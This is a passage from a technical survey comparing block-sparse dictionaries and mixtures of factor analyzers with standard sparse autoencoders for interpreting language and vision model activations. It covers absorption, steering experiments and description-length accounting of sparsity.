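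The results for concept families are more robust. Dalili and Mahdavi adapted the test to ten families, including weekdays, months, countries, colors and animals, this time counting a whole block as one unit. SASA had the lowest mean absorption at all three dictionary sizes and all three sparsity levels they tried, although it was practically tied with TopK in the largest dictionary with 240 active coordinates (58.1% against 58.6%). Larger units have an advantage on this test because a block that contains both "weekday" and "Tuesday" can't absorb from itself. Blocks are meant to provide this advantage, but a standard SAE with its latents grouped after training would have it too, and Dalili and Mahdavi did not test one.

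They also tested whether the member of a family can be identified from the unit that detects the family. For weekdays, they took the SASA block that best detected weekday names and trained a linear classifier to predict the day from its six coordinates. Each standard SAE could use up to six latents. SASA averaged 86.2% across the families, and the best standard SAE, BatchTopK, averaged 68.9%. But the selection excluded any unit that fired on fewer than half of a family's examples. An SAE with a separate latent for each weekday would distinguish the days perfectly, yet none of those latents would qualify. The test therefore shows that blocks represent a family and its members together, but not that standard SAEs fail to distinguish the members. With a budget of four blocks or 24 latents, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

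On Mistral-7B, SASA had 4.4% full first-letter absorption, against 17.0% for a published SAE, and recovered slightly more of the loss (95.1% against 94.1%). This is weaker evidence because the published SAE had twice as many atoms, twice as much training data and an average of 285 active latents, while SASA had about 80 active coordinates. In GPT-2, absorption in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose steeply with the number of active latents, so the difference in sparsity may explain part of the absorption gap.

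### What blocks cost in GPT-2

SASA's loss-recovery score is 98.7%, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for standard SAEs, so it leaves three to four times as much of the loss unrecovered. Some of this gap may come from SASA's rank penalty, which also slightly lowered explained variance on artificial data.

Whether SASA is more or less sparse than BatchTopK depends on whether one counts coordinates or blocks. In dictionaries with 12,288 atoms, SASA needed 240 active coordinates to recover 99.3% of the loss, while BatchTopK needed 60. Those 240 coordinates belong to 40 blocks, so SASA used four times as many coordinates but a third fewer units if each block counts as one.

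SASA also does worse than standard SAEs on automated explanation. A language model reads passages on which a unit fires, writes a short explanation, and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the unit. SASA scored 83.2%, and the standard SAEs scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block covering several related values is harder to describe in one explanation. For example, one block in GPT-2 fires on the names of sports, on championships such as the Super Bowl, and on awards such as the Heisman Trophy. The automated explanation was "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", which leaves out the sports themselves.

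A lower score could also mean that some blocks mix unrelated features, and the average can't distinguish the two explanations. The test also uses only each block's norm, so a block gets no credit if its coordinates separate sports from awards.

### Wider and narrower blocks

To see whether the gains come from the blocks themselves, Dalili and Mahdavi varied the block width and kept the number of active coordinates fixed. These are the results with 12,288 atoms and 120 active coordinates:

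| Block width | Active blocks | Loss recovered | Mean first-letter absorption | Mean family absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

Family absorption falls steeply with width, while first-letter absorption hardly changes. This makes sense if "starts with S" needs only one direction and a family such as countries needs several. The three standard SAEs of this size had 50% to 52% family absorption, so blocks of two did not improve on them.

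Widening the blocks can raise or lower absorption. With 240 active coordinates, family absorption was 36.6% for blocks of six and 50.5% for blocks of eight. But in the larger dictionary used for the main comparison, reducing the width from six to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% and mean first-letter absorption from 11.3% to 13.9%.

### Steering months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

The measures so far show what a block responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this in layer 8 of Mistral-7B with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The model normally gives weekday names a total probability of 90.0% as the next word, and month names 86.1% in similar prompts about months. They found the block that best detected each kind of name and intervened at the position of the earlier name.

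In the removal experiment, they deleted the part of the activation that lay in the block's eight-dimensional subspace. The probability of a weekday name fell to 45.2%, and that of a month name to 40.9%. They ran four controls:

- Removing the subspace of the second-best detector left 88.1% for weekdays and 85.9% for months.
- Removing the other concept's block (months for weekdays, and the reverse) left 88.9% and 84.7%.
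- Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace changed neither probability.
- Subtracting a random vector as long as the removed part left 89.7% and 86.2%.

The effect therefore depends on which subspace is changed, not just on the size of the change. But almost half of the original probability remained, so the model must also have information about the name elsewhere, perhaps in other directions or in positions that had received it in earlier layers.

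The addition experiment replaced the weekday or month name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution for weekdays or months. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1% and of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. With control vectors of the same length, the probability was at most 11.3%. Even in sentences written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%.

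These results are strong evidence that the blocks influence the model, but weaker evidence that having several dimensions helps. Adding an average vector steers along a single direction, which a standard SAE also allows, and the experiment didn't compare against one. The total probability of all weekday names also doesn't show whether moving from Monday to Tuesday inside the block would change the predicted day.

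### Measurements on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues measured class detection, spatial smoothness and linear-probe performance across whole dictionaries for DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Their results on lighting, curves and image generation come from individual blocks they picked out.

To test class detection, they looked for the single block that best detects each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They used the labels to fit a direction inside each block, took the highest value along it across an image's 196 patches, and chose the best threshold. Blocks detected classes better than SAE latents at every number of active units, and the advantage grew with block width. However, a wider block gives the fit more directions to choose from, whereas an SAE latent's direction is fixed. A block dictionary also has more active coordinates than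 an SAE with the same number of active units. Both differences would favor wider blocks even if their subspaces matched no real concept.

To measure smoothness, they mapped where the strongest units fired in each image and summed the differences between neighboring patches. With 64 active units, the maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother than those for single latents. We would expect this if a block covers a whole object and an SAE latent covers only one part of it. But a block that merged unrelated features of neighboring patches would also produce a smooth map, so smoothness alone doesn't show that a block has one meaning.

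Fel and colleagues tested how much useful information the codes contain by training linear probes, which are simple linear models, on the codes and on the raw activations for three tasks. The codes did better at classifying images. They came close to the raw activations, but did not surpass them, at estimating depth and at segmentation, which labels each region of an image. The gain in classification may be partly due to size, because a code has thousands of entries and a DINOv3 activation has only 768. Blocks don't improve accuracy on segmentation or depth, so the reason to use them for those tasks would have to be that they are easier to interpret.

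### Lighting and curves

To look for blocks that represent a physical property, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting across all twelve objects. Two blocks stood out. One varied with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other with the amount of cast shadow. The norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and both blocks were active on every object.

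This is a better test than inspecting photographs because the true lighting is known. But Fel and colleagues picked the two blocks because they varied with the lighting in this series, so some agreement was guaranteed. They don't report a test on objects left out of the selection. They also write that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they don't report an SAE's results on the same images. The closest match they found was between the block norm and brightness, which is a single number that an ordinary latent could also represent.

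The InceptionV1 result makes more use of a block's dimensions. InceptionV1 is an older image classifier, and researchers had already found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents filled gaps between these neurons but also covered one range each. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that stayed active at every orientation. They rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees and split the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ into harmonics:

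$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big),$$

where $m_0$, $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%. The second harmonic would explain why some of the known curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

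Any response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher ones were not an artifact. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. The network's own curve response, before it entered the block, had larger shares in both harmonics than the block did, so the higher harmonics come from the network.

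This rules out noise, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the harmonics are a by-product of detectors tuned to different orientations. The noise was spread over 900 harmonics, so almost any smooth response would exceed it at the lowest few. For example, suppose a ring of identical detectors has bell-shaped responses that fall to half their peak about 30 degrees from the preferred orientation. If the response is proportional to $e^{5\cos(\theta - \theta_i)}$ for a detector with preferred orientation $\theta_i$, the first three harmonics have about 57%, 30% and 10% of the variance. In their article for Goodfire, Fel and colleagues instead call the harmonics symmetries that the model has learned. The finding that one block covers all orientations holds under either explanation.

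Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a similar approach with artificial images that varied in color, position, orientation, frequency and shape. They found blocks dedicated to each property in dictionaries for DINOv3 and CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), but most features were spread over several blocks.

### Steering image generators and robots

Fel and colleagues also trained a block dictionary on the image generator SDXL. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel, held the pretzel block at a chosen position for four generation steps, and repeated this for other positions. The pretzels had different twists and braids. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a grid to the positions the block actually takes and generated an image at each grid point. Nearby points gave similar images, but the axes of the grid had no clear meaning.

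These are selected examples. Fel and colleagues report no success rate and no comparison with SAE steering. They argue that staying within a block's usual range should keep images realistic, but they report no measure of image quality to test this.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) supplies the missing comparison for a different kind of model, one that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The researchers trained three-dimensional blocks and ordinary SAEs on the same 52 million activations. They told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the features of the instruction's noun to make it choose another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE latents. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5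 latents, but each block has three coordinates, so the block edits involved nearly three times as many coordinates.

The advantage did not extend to every kind of edit. In a separate test, the researchers measured how much of the effect of replacing whole activations a few selected features could reproduce in new scenes:

| What the edit changes | Blocks: units used | Blocks: effect reproduced | SAE: units used | SAE: effect reproduced |
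|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Target position | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

For image tokens, the SAE edits carried over to new scenes much better than the block edits did. This is surprising because the case for blocks is supposed to be strongest in vision. The paper concludes that blocks are "not uniformly superior".

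### Do blocks suit language?

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly to language or video, would fit as badly as a standard SAE fits a sum of manifolds. They expect that features that form hierarchies, overlap or unfold over time will need other designs. A plain block dictionary encodes each token separately and cannot represent one block's feature as a special case of another's. Fel and colleagues did not test their suspicion on a language model.

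SASA's results are compatible with blocks fitting language poorly, because Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks with standard SAEs, which may fit it even worse. Their results for concept families show that blocks suit some features of text, but they chose the ten families in advance, and all are categories whose members are easy to list. These results provide little evidence about whether blocks suit features that persist over many tokens, such as the topic of a paragraph.

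The poorer reconstruction gives some support to the suspicion, though for a different reason. An active SASA block uses six coordinates even when its feature needs only one. Reconstruction got worse as blocks got wider, which suggests that many features in GPT-2 need fewer than six dimensions. Even blocks of two recovered less of the loss than standard SAEs of the same size (99.0% against 99.5% to 99.6%). Blocks in DINOv3 use about three dimensions on average, so GPT-2 may have more features for which a single direction is enough.

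A direct test would compare blocks with a hierarchical or time-aware dictionary on the same text activations, but neither group ran one. The robot experiments provide some indirect evidence. In their Goodfire article, Fel and colleagues cited robot models as a setting likely to need its own variant, because the activations follow a path through time. Yet ordinary blocks, which ignore time, steered the robot more reliably than SAE latents did when the edit was to a word in the instruction. Blocks can therefore improve on single directions even when they fit the activations imperfectly, at least for features such as the name of an object.

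## How should sparsity be counted when latents have several dimensions?

A dictionary with 8,192 blocks of three atoms and 16 active blocks can naturally be compared with either of two standard SAEs. One has 24,576 atoms and 48 active latents, matching the dictionary's number of atoms and active coordinates. The other has 8,192 atoms and 16 active latents, matching its number of blocks and active blocks. If latents may be negative, the choice of SAE largely determines which design reconstructs better. The larger SAE can use the same atoms as the block dictionary and activate any 48 of them, so its best possible reconstruction is at least as good. The block dictionary can match the smaller SAE by having one of that SAE's atoms in each block and keeping the other coordinates at zero.

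Dalili and Mahdavi's results for GPT-2 support either conclusion, depending on the count. All of these dictionaries have 12,288 atoms, and the percentages are loss recovered:

| Block width | With 15 active blocks | With 120 active coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Wider blocks look better than narrower ones when the number of active blocks is fixed, but worse when the number of active coordinates is fixed. Fixing the number of active blocks lets wider blocks use up to four times as many coordinates.

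The total number of atoms matters too. Fel and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed in their DINOv3 experiments, so a dictionary with blocks of four had four times as many atoms as one with single directions. Explained variance rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the block width. Greater width should help, because a wide block can represent anything a narrower one can. A single block as wide as the activation would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, so reconstruction alone can't determine the right width.

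### Counting bits

Description length puts all these quantities on one scale. It is the number of bits needed to send an activation, at a chosen accuracy, to someone who has the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to SAEs. The sender has to name the active latents and give their values. With $L_0$ active latents out of $m$, and $B$ bits per value, this takes at most about

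$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m) \text{ bits}.$$

A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, uses 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would then be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits and its value another 7, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently from multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.) The SAE has the shortest description, but the comparison favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

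Counting latents and counting bits can lead to different choices. Suppose two unrelated features are each present 10% of the time, with one latent for each. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both features are present lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.94 to 0.95. On MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had atoms resembling pen strokes, while wider SAEs with fewer active latents had atoms resembling whole digits.

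Statisticians had already used code lengths to study groups of coefficients. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, assign each set $F$ of nonzero coefficients a code length $\mathrm{cl}(F)$, with shorter codes for more likely sets. They then penalize

$$|F| + \mathrm{cl}(F),$$

where $|F|$ is the number of coefficients in the set. Naming $g$ out of $m$ groups costs $g\log_2(2m)$ bits, and naming $s$ out of $p$ separate coefficients costs $s\log_2(2p)$. For the dictionaries at the start of this section, that is 224 bits for 16 blocks and 748 bits for 48 atoms. Huang and colleagues showed that vectors with a small total are easier to estimate from limited data. They avoid the name "minimum description length" because their penalty differs from the standard one.

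### The four costs of a block code

Fel and colleagues use four terms. For $G$ blocks of width $b$, with $k$ active, the description length of an activation is

$$L_\delta(x) = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(z)}_{\text{coordinates}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(r)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{T}L(D)}_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks. Identifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, and identifying 48 of 24,576 atoms takes about 497. Both numbers are lower than with Huang and colleagues' code, mainly because the order in which the blocks or atoms are listed doesn't matter. The block dictionary therefore needs about 333 fewer bits for this term than an SAE with the same number of atoms and active coordinates. The SAE can make up the difference only if its freer choice of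 atoms saves at least that many bits in the other terms.

The second term is the cost of the coordinates inside the active blocks:

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta},\, 0\Big).$$

Here $p_g$ is how often block $g$ fires, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ is the variance of its code along its $j$th principal axis when it fires, and $\delta$ is the mean squared error allowed in each direction. The formula gives the minimum number of bits if the coordinates are Gaussian. A coordinate with a variance of $100\,\delta$ needs 3.3 bits. One with a variance below $\delta$ needs none, because replacing it with its mean already keeps the error below $\delta$.

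The third term applies the same formula to the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, which is whatever the blocks leave unexplained.

The last term spreads the cost of the dictionary over the $T$ tokens or patches it describes. A block of width $b$ in an $n$-dimensional space takes $b(n-b)$ numbers to specify, and Fel and colleagues set

$$L(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G\,b\,(n-b)\log_2 T.$$

Storing a dictionary of 8,192 blocks of three atoms takes only about one bit per patch when spread over 250 million image patches. With that much data, extra atoms add little storage per patch, but they increase the number of bits needed to identify each active unit.

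### How accurate a reconstruction has to be

The result depends on $\delta$, since finer accuracy makes more coordinates worth sending. To find a reasonable level, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes already trained on three tasks. Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore focused on an error of 20% of the variance and also reported results at 10%, 5% and 1%.

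A level of 0.8 may be too lenient for a dictionary. Rounding spreads small errors over all entries of an activation, whereas a dictionary can lose a rare feature entirely. Two reconstructions with the same $R^2$ could therefore differ in how much useful information they keep.

### The best block size for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained each of their three designs in 96 configurations, 288 in total, on the final layer of DINOv3. Block widths ranged from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. They left out combinations with more than about 160,000 atoms or 400 active coordinates.

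The Grassmannian featurizer had its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, usually close to three. For the vanilla featurizer, the best width was between one and three. A block of width one is a single direction, so in some settings it gained nothing from blocks. The group lasso featurizer tolerated the widest blocks but needed longer descriptions of the residual.

The best width fell as the number of blocks grew. With 32,768 blocks, however, the limit on atoms ruled out widths above four, so the experiment couldn't have found a larger optimum there. Fel and colleagues also caution that the minima are shallow and the tested widths are far apart, so they trust the general direction of the result more than any particular width.

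The saving of 333 bits on names doesn't explain these optima, because Fel and colleagues compared widths at a fixed number of blocks and active blocks, where naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every width. In their comparison, a dictionary with blocks of three has three times as many atoms and active coordinates as a dictionary of single atoms. The sweep also contains more closely matched pairs, such as 4,096 blocks of two with eight active and 8,192 single atoms with 16 active. Comparing those pairs would test whether using fewer bits for names outweighs the loss of freedom in choosing atoms, but the main comparison doesn't use them.

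The calculation also uses a smoothed formula for the number of bits, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$, which Fel and colleagues chose to make the best width steadier as $\delta$ changed. The smoothing can change which width is best. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of patches and has a variance of 2 when present, and let $\delta = 0.2$. Giving it an extra coordinate takes about 0.017 bits per patch under either formula. Omitting that coordinate adds only 0.02 to the average variance of the residual. If the residual contains nothing else in that direction, this adds no bits under the original formula but 0.069 bits per patch under the smoothed one. The wider block therefore uses fewer bits than the narrower one under the smoothed formula, but more under the original.

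### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may leave some of its dimensions nearly idle. Fel and colleagues measure this with the stable rank. If the rows of a matrix $Z_g$ are the codes of block $g$, its stable rank is

$$\frac{\|Z_g\|_F^2}{\|Z_g\|_2^2}.$$

When a block's codes average to zero, their stable rank is their total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It equals 1 for a line and 2 for an evenly covered circle centered on the origin. In DINOv3, the average stable rank leveled off between two and four even for blocks of 16, and Fel and colleagues conclude that its features are roughly three-dimensional.

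This measure gives weak directions little weight, though. The curve block in InceptionV1 had 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance in its first three harmonics. If each harmonic splits its variance evenly between two perpendicular directions, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4 despite using at least six directions. The appendix describes applying the ratio to the code's covariance matrix, which would lower the value to about 2.3.

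A second measure, the effective rank, gives weak directions more weight. It is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares of variance along the principal axes. Fel and colleagues divide it by the block width to get the utilization. Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 had a utilization of roughly 0.6 to 0.66, or an effective rank of about ten. A typical block therefore has three dimensions or ten, depending on whether its weaker directions belong to the feature.

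Group lasso blocks of 16 dimensions had a utilization of only about 0.17, or fewer than three effective dimensions per block. Fel and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage. Low utilization would be correct if the features had only three dimensions, but the higher residual costs suggest that these blocks also lost useful directions.

A block can also use more dimensions than its feature has. When Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA's rank penalty on artificial data, blocks for one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions.

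In another of their tests, each activation combined four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions, and every dictionary had 32 active coordinates. SASA used four active blocks of eight, without the penalty. This table shows how much of the variance in the features' subspaces each dictionary explained:

| Feature dimension | TopK SAE | SASA, blocks of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
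| 16 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

No single width suits all of these features. Blocks of several sizes are the obvious remedy, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get them to train well, even with a selection rule that penalized larger blocks more.

### Do fewer bits make features easier to understand?

The Gaussian formula depends only on variances, so it doesn't account for a feature's shape. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 2, with an allowed error of 0.02 per direction, the formula gives 6.6 bits for the two coordinates. A filled Gaussian cloud with the same variances would need all 6.6 bits. But because the circle's radius never changes, the sender needs to transmit only the angle. About 19 evenly spaced points around the circle are accurate enough, and specifying one of them takes 4.2 bits.

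Minimizing description length can also favor merging unrelated features. Suppose two straight features never occur together, and each has a variance of $10\,\delta$ when active. If they have separate blocks, the active feature's coordinate takes 1.7 bits. If they share a block, each coordinate has half the variance on average, and the two coordinates together take 2.3 bits. But pairing all features this way halves the number of blocks, so naming an active block takes one bit less. Merging therefore saves about a third of a bit per active feature. At finer accuracy, where the variance is $100\,\delta$, merging would add more bits than it removes. An optimum of two to four dimensions per block is therefore weak evidence that the features themselves have that many.

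Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study a similar conflict for single directions in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They count active latents instead of bits, and assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent. In one example, an SAE has two latents for three concepts, A, B and C. It can use one latent for B and one for C, or replace the latent for B with one for A and B together. The mixed latent gives a lower error whenever B occurs more often with A than without it. More generally, if the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts, one that keeps them separate must have more active latents or a larger error.

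Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require, in addition to brevity, that a person can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. They say group-sparse autoencoders can meet this requirement, with each block explained as one multidimensional feature. Description length doesn't show whether a trained block has such an explanation, and the available tests of interpretability may not be reliable either. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine scores on SAEs for Gemma, and none clearly changed with sparsity and error as their theory predicts. For automated explanation with TopK SAEs, 89% of the pairs they compared went in the opposite direction from the prediction. However, the theory describes the best possible SAE at each level of sparsity and error, so the mismatch could also come from the trained SAEs being far from that optimum.

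## Can a curved feature be modelled by many flat pieces?

A block covers a whole flat subspace, even if the feature it represents occupies only a curve within that subspace. Local linear models instead approximate the curve with many small flat pieces, as a polygon approximates a circle. Each piece has its own center and need not pass through the origin.

### Points and chords on a circle

The simplest piece is a single point. Suppose eight points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a model replaces every position on the circle with the nearest of them. The error is largest halfway between two neighboring points, 22.5 degrees from each, where it is $2\sin 11.25^\circ = 0.39$. Straight chords between neighboring points reduce the largest error to $1 - \cos 22.5^\circ = 0.076$.

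| Number of pieces | Worst error with points | Worst error with chords |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.390 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 0.005 |

With $N$ pieces, the two errors are about $\pi/N$ and $\pi^2/2N^2$, so doubling $N$ halves the first and quarters the second.

Surfaces need more pieces than curves. The number of points needed to approximate a smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension $r$ with error $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-r}$, but the number of flat patches needed is proportional to only $\varepsilon^{-r/2}$. Halving the error on a sphere therefore takes four times as many points or twice as many patches.

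### The mixture of factor analyzers

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave an exact method for fitting a statistical model made of such patches. The model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), treats each data point as the result of four steps:

1. Choose one of $K$ components, with probability $\pi_k$ for component $k$.
2. Start at that component's center $\mu_k$.
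3. Draw a few coordinates $z$ from a standard normal distribution and move by $W_k z$. The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the directions in which the component extends.
4. Add a little independent noise to every entry.

In one line,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi),$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix shared by all components. Each component is a Gaussian cloud that is wide along its loadings and thin in other directions, and the density of the data is

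$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\big).$$

Using few loadings keeps the model's parameter count small. An unrestricted Gaussian over Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 entries needs 8.4 million numbers for its covariance, while ten loadings take about 41,000.

The Gaussian shape also limits how far each piece extends. Ghahramani and Hinton point out that principal component analysis does not penalize distance within its subspace. In a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), probability falls with distance from a component's center, so distant points are not assigned to that component just because they lie in its plane.

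To encode an activation, the model computes how likely each component is to have produced it. This probability is the component's responsibility:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, W_k W_k^\top + \Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, W_j W_j^\top + \Psi)}.$$

It then estimates the coordinates inside each component and averages the components' reconstructions:

$$\hat{z}_k = \big(I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k\big)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k\big).$$

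Responsibilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, expect one component to dominate when the data have many dimensions. The reconstruction is then the center of one region plus an offset within it. As with a block, the subspace has a fixed meaning but its axes do not.

For example, eight components can cover the unit circle, one for each 45-degree arc. The component for the arc around 0 degrees has its center at the arc's average, $(0.974, 0)$, and one vertical loading of length 0.22. With a noise variance of 0.0005, this component has a responsibility of almost exactly 1 for the point at 15 degrees, $(0.966, 0.259)$. It reconstructs the point as its center plus an offset of $(0, 0.256)$, which gives $(0.974, 0.256)$, an error of about 0.009. At 22.5 degrees, where their arcs meet, two neighboring components have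 a responsibility of 0.5 each.

A single component with two loadings could also contain this circle, as a block does, but the component's density would be highest at the circle's center, where there are no points. Replacing it with the eight narrow components raises the average log-likelihood from −2.1 to about 0.4. Maximizing likelihood therefore tends to cut a curve into pieces when extra components are available. An MFA fragments manifolds by design, although each fragment keeps its own local coordinates.

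### Regions in two language models

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied MFAs to language models. They trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 million activations to train each one. They initialized the centers with K-means, a clustering method that assigns every point to its nearest center, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent.

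Shafran and colleagues gave every component ten loadings, whatever the shape of its region. They chose a uniform rank to keep training manageable, although Ghahramani and Beal's *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* had introduced a way to infer both the number of components and the dimension of each from the data.

Some learned regions are narrow and cover a specific word or pattern, while others cover a broad theme. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Its center promotes continuations such as "Museum" and "Championship", and three of its loadings separate historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. A broad region covers genres of fiction, with loadings for fantasy, television series and spy stories. Adding components made more regions narrow in Gemma, but most remained broad in Llama even with 32,000 components.

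A language model assigned these labels. Its broad and narrow labels exactly matched those of three people on a sample of 29 regions. People agreed much less about whether a loading tracks meaning or grammatical form (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the paper's finding that broad regions vary more in meaning is less secure.

Flat pieces have the same advantage over points in reconstructing activations as they do on the circle. At all four layers, an MFA with 1,000 components did at least as well as K-means with 32,000 centers, even though it stores only 11,000 vectors. But increasing the number of components from 1,000 to 32,000 reduced the mean squared error by only 18% to 30%, whereas using 32 times as many chords on a circle would reduce it about a millionfold. Activations evidently vary in many more than ten directions around each center, as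 one would expect if many features vary at once.

### Are regions easier to interpret than SAE latents?

Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with MFAs and 50 with public SAEs, and judged whether each part of a decomposition made sense in its context. They computed what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the MFAs and 0.29 for the SAEs. By a simple count, about 75% of the active SAE latents were not interpretable from the context.

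This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent passed if its published description related to the context. A language model had written that description from the latent's strongest examples, and a good latent with a poor description would fail. An MFA offset passed if the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbors in the region but not with the farthest points.

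The score also favors decompositions with few parts. An MFA has only a center and an offset, so a long, interpretable center can give a high score whatever the offset contains. The score doesn't penalize reconstruction error. K-means would have only one part per activation, and could score well just because its clusters have recognizable themes.

### Finding and changing what a model uses

A stronger test is whether the parts correspond to variables in the model's computation. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from the interpretability benchmark MIB. In RAVEL, the aim is to find the part of an activation that represents an entity's continent, country or language, and in MCQA, the part that represents the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Swapping the right part between two prompts should change the model's answer in a predictable way.

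For SAEs and MFAs, a mask learned from labeled examples determined which parts to exchange. The comparison also included Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), a supervised baseline, and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the strongest supervised method. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Model and task | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
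| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFAs beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs for this comparison rather than using the 12 large ones. They trained them on the benchmark's own training prompts, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best setting. The SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries, so part of the MFAs' lead over them may come from training on the benchmark's prompts.

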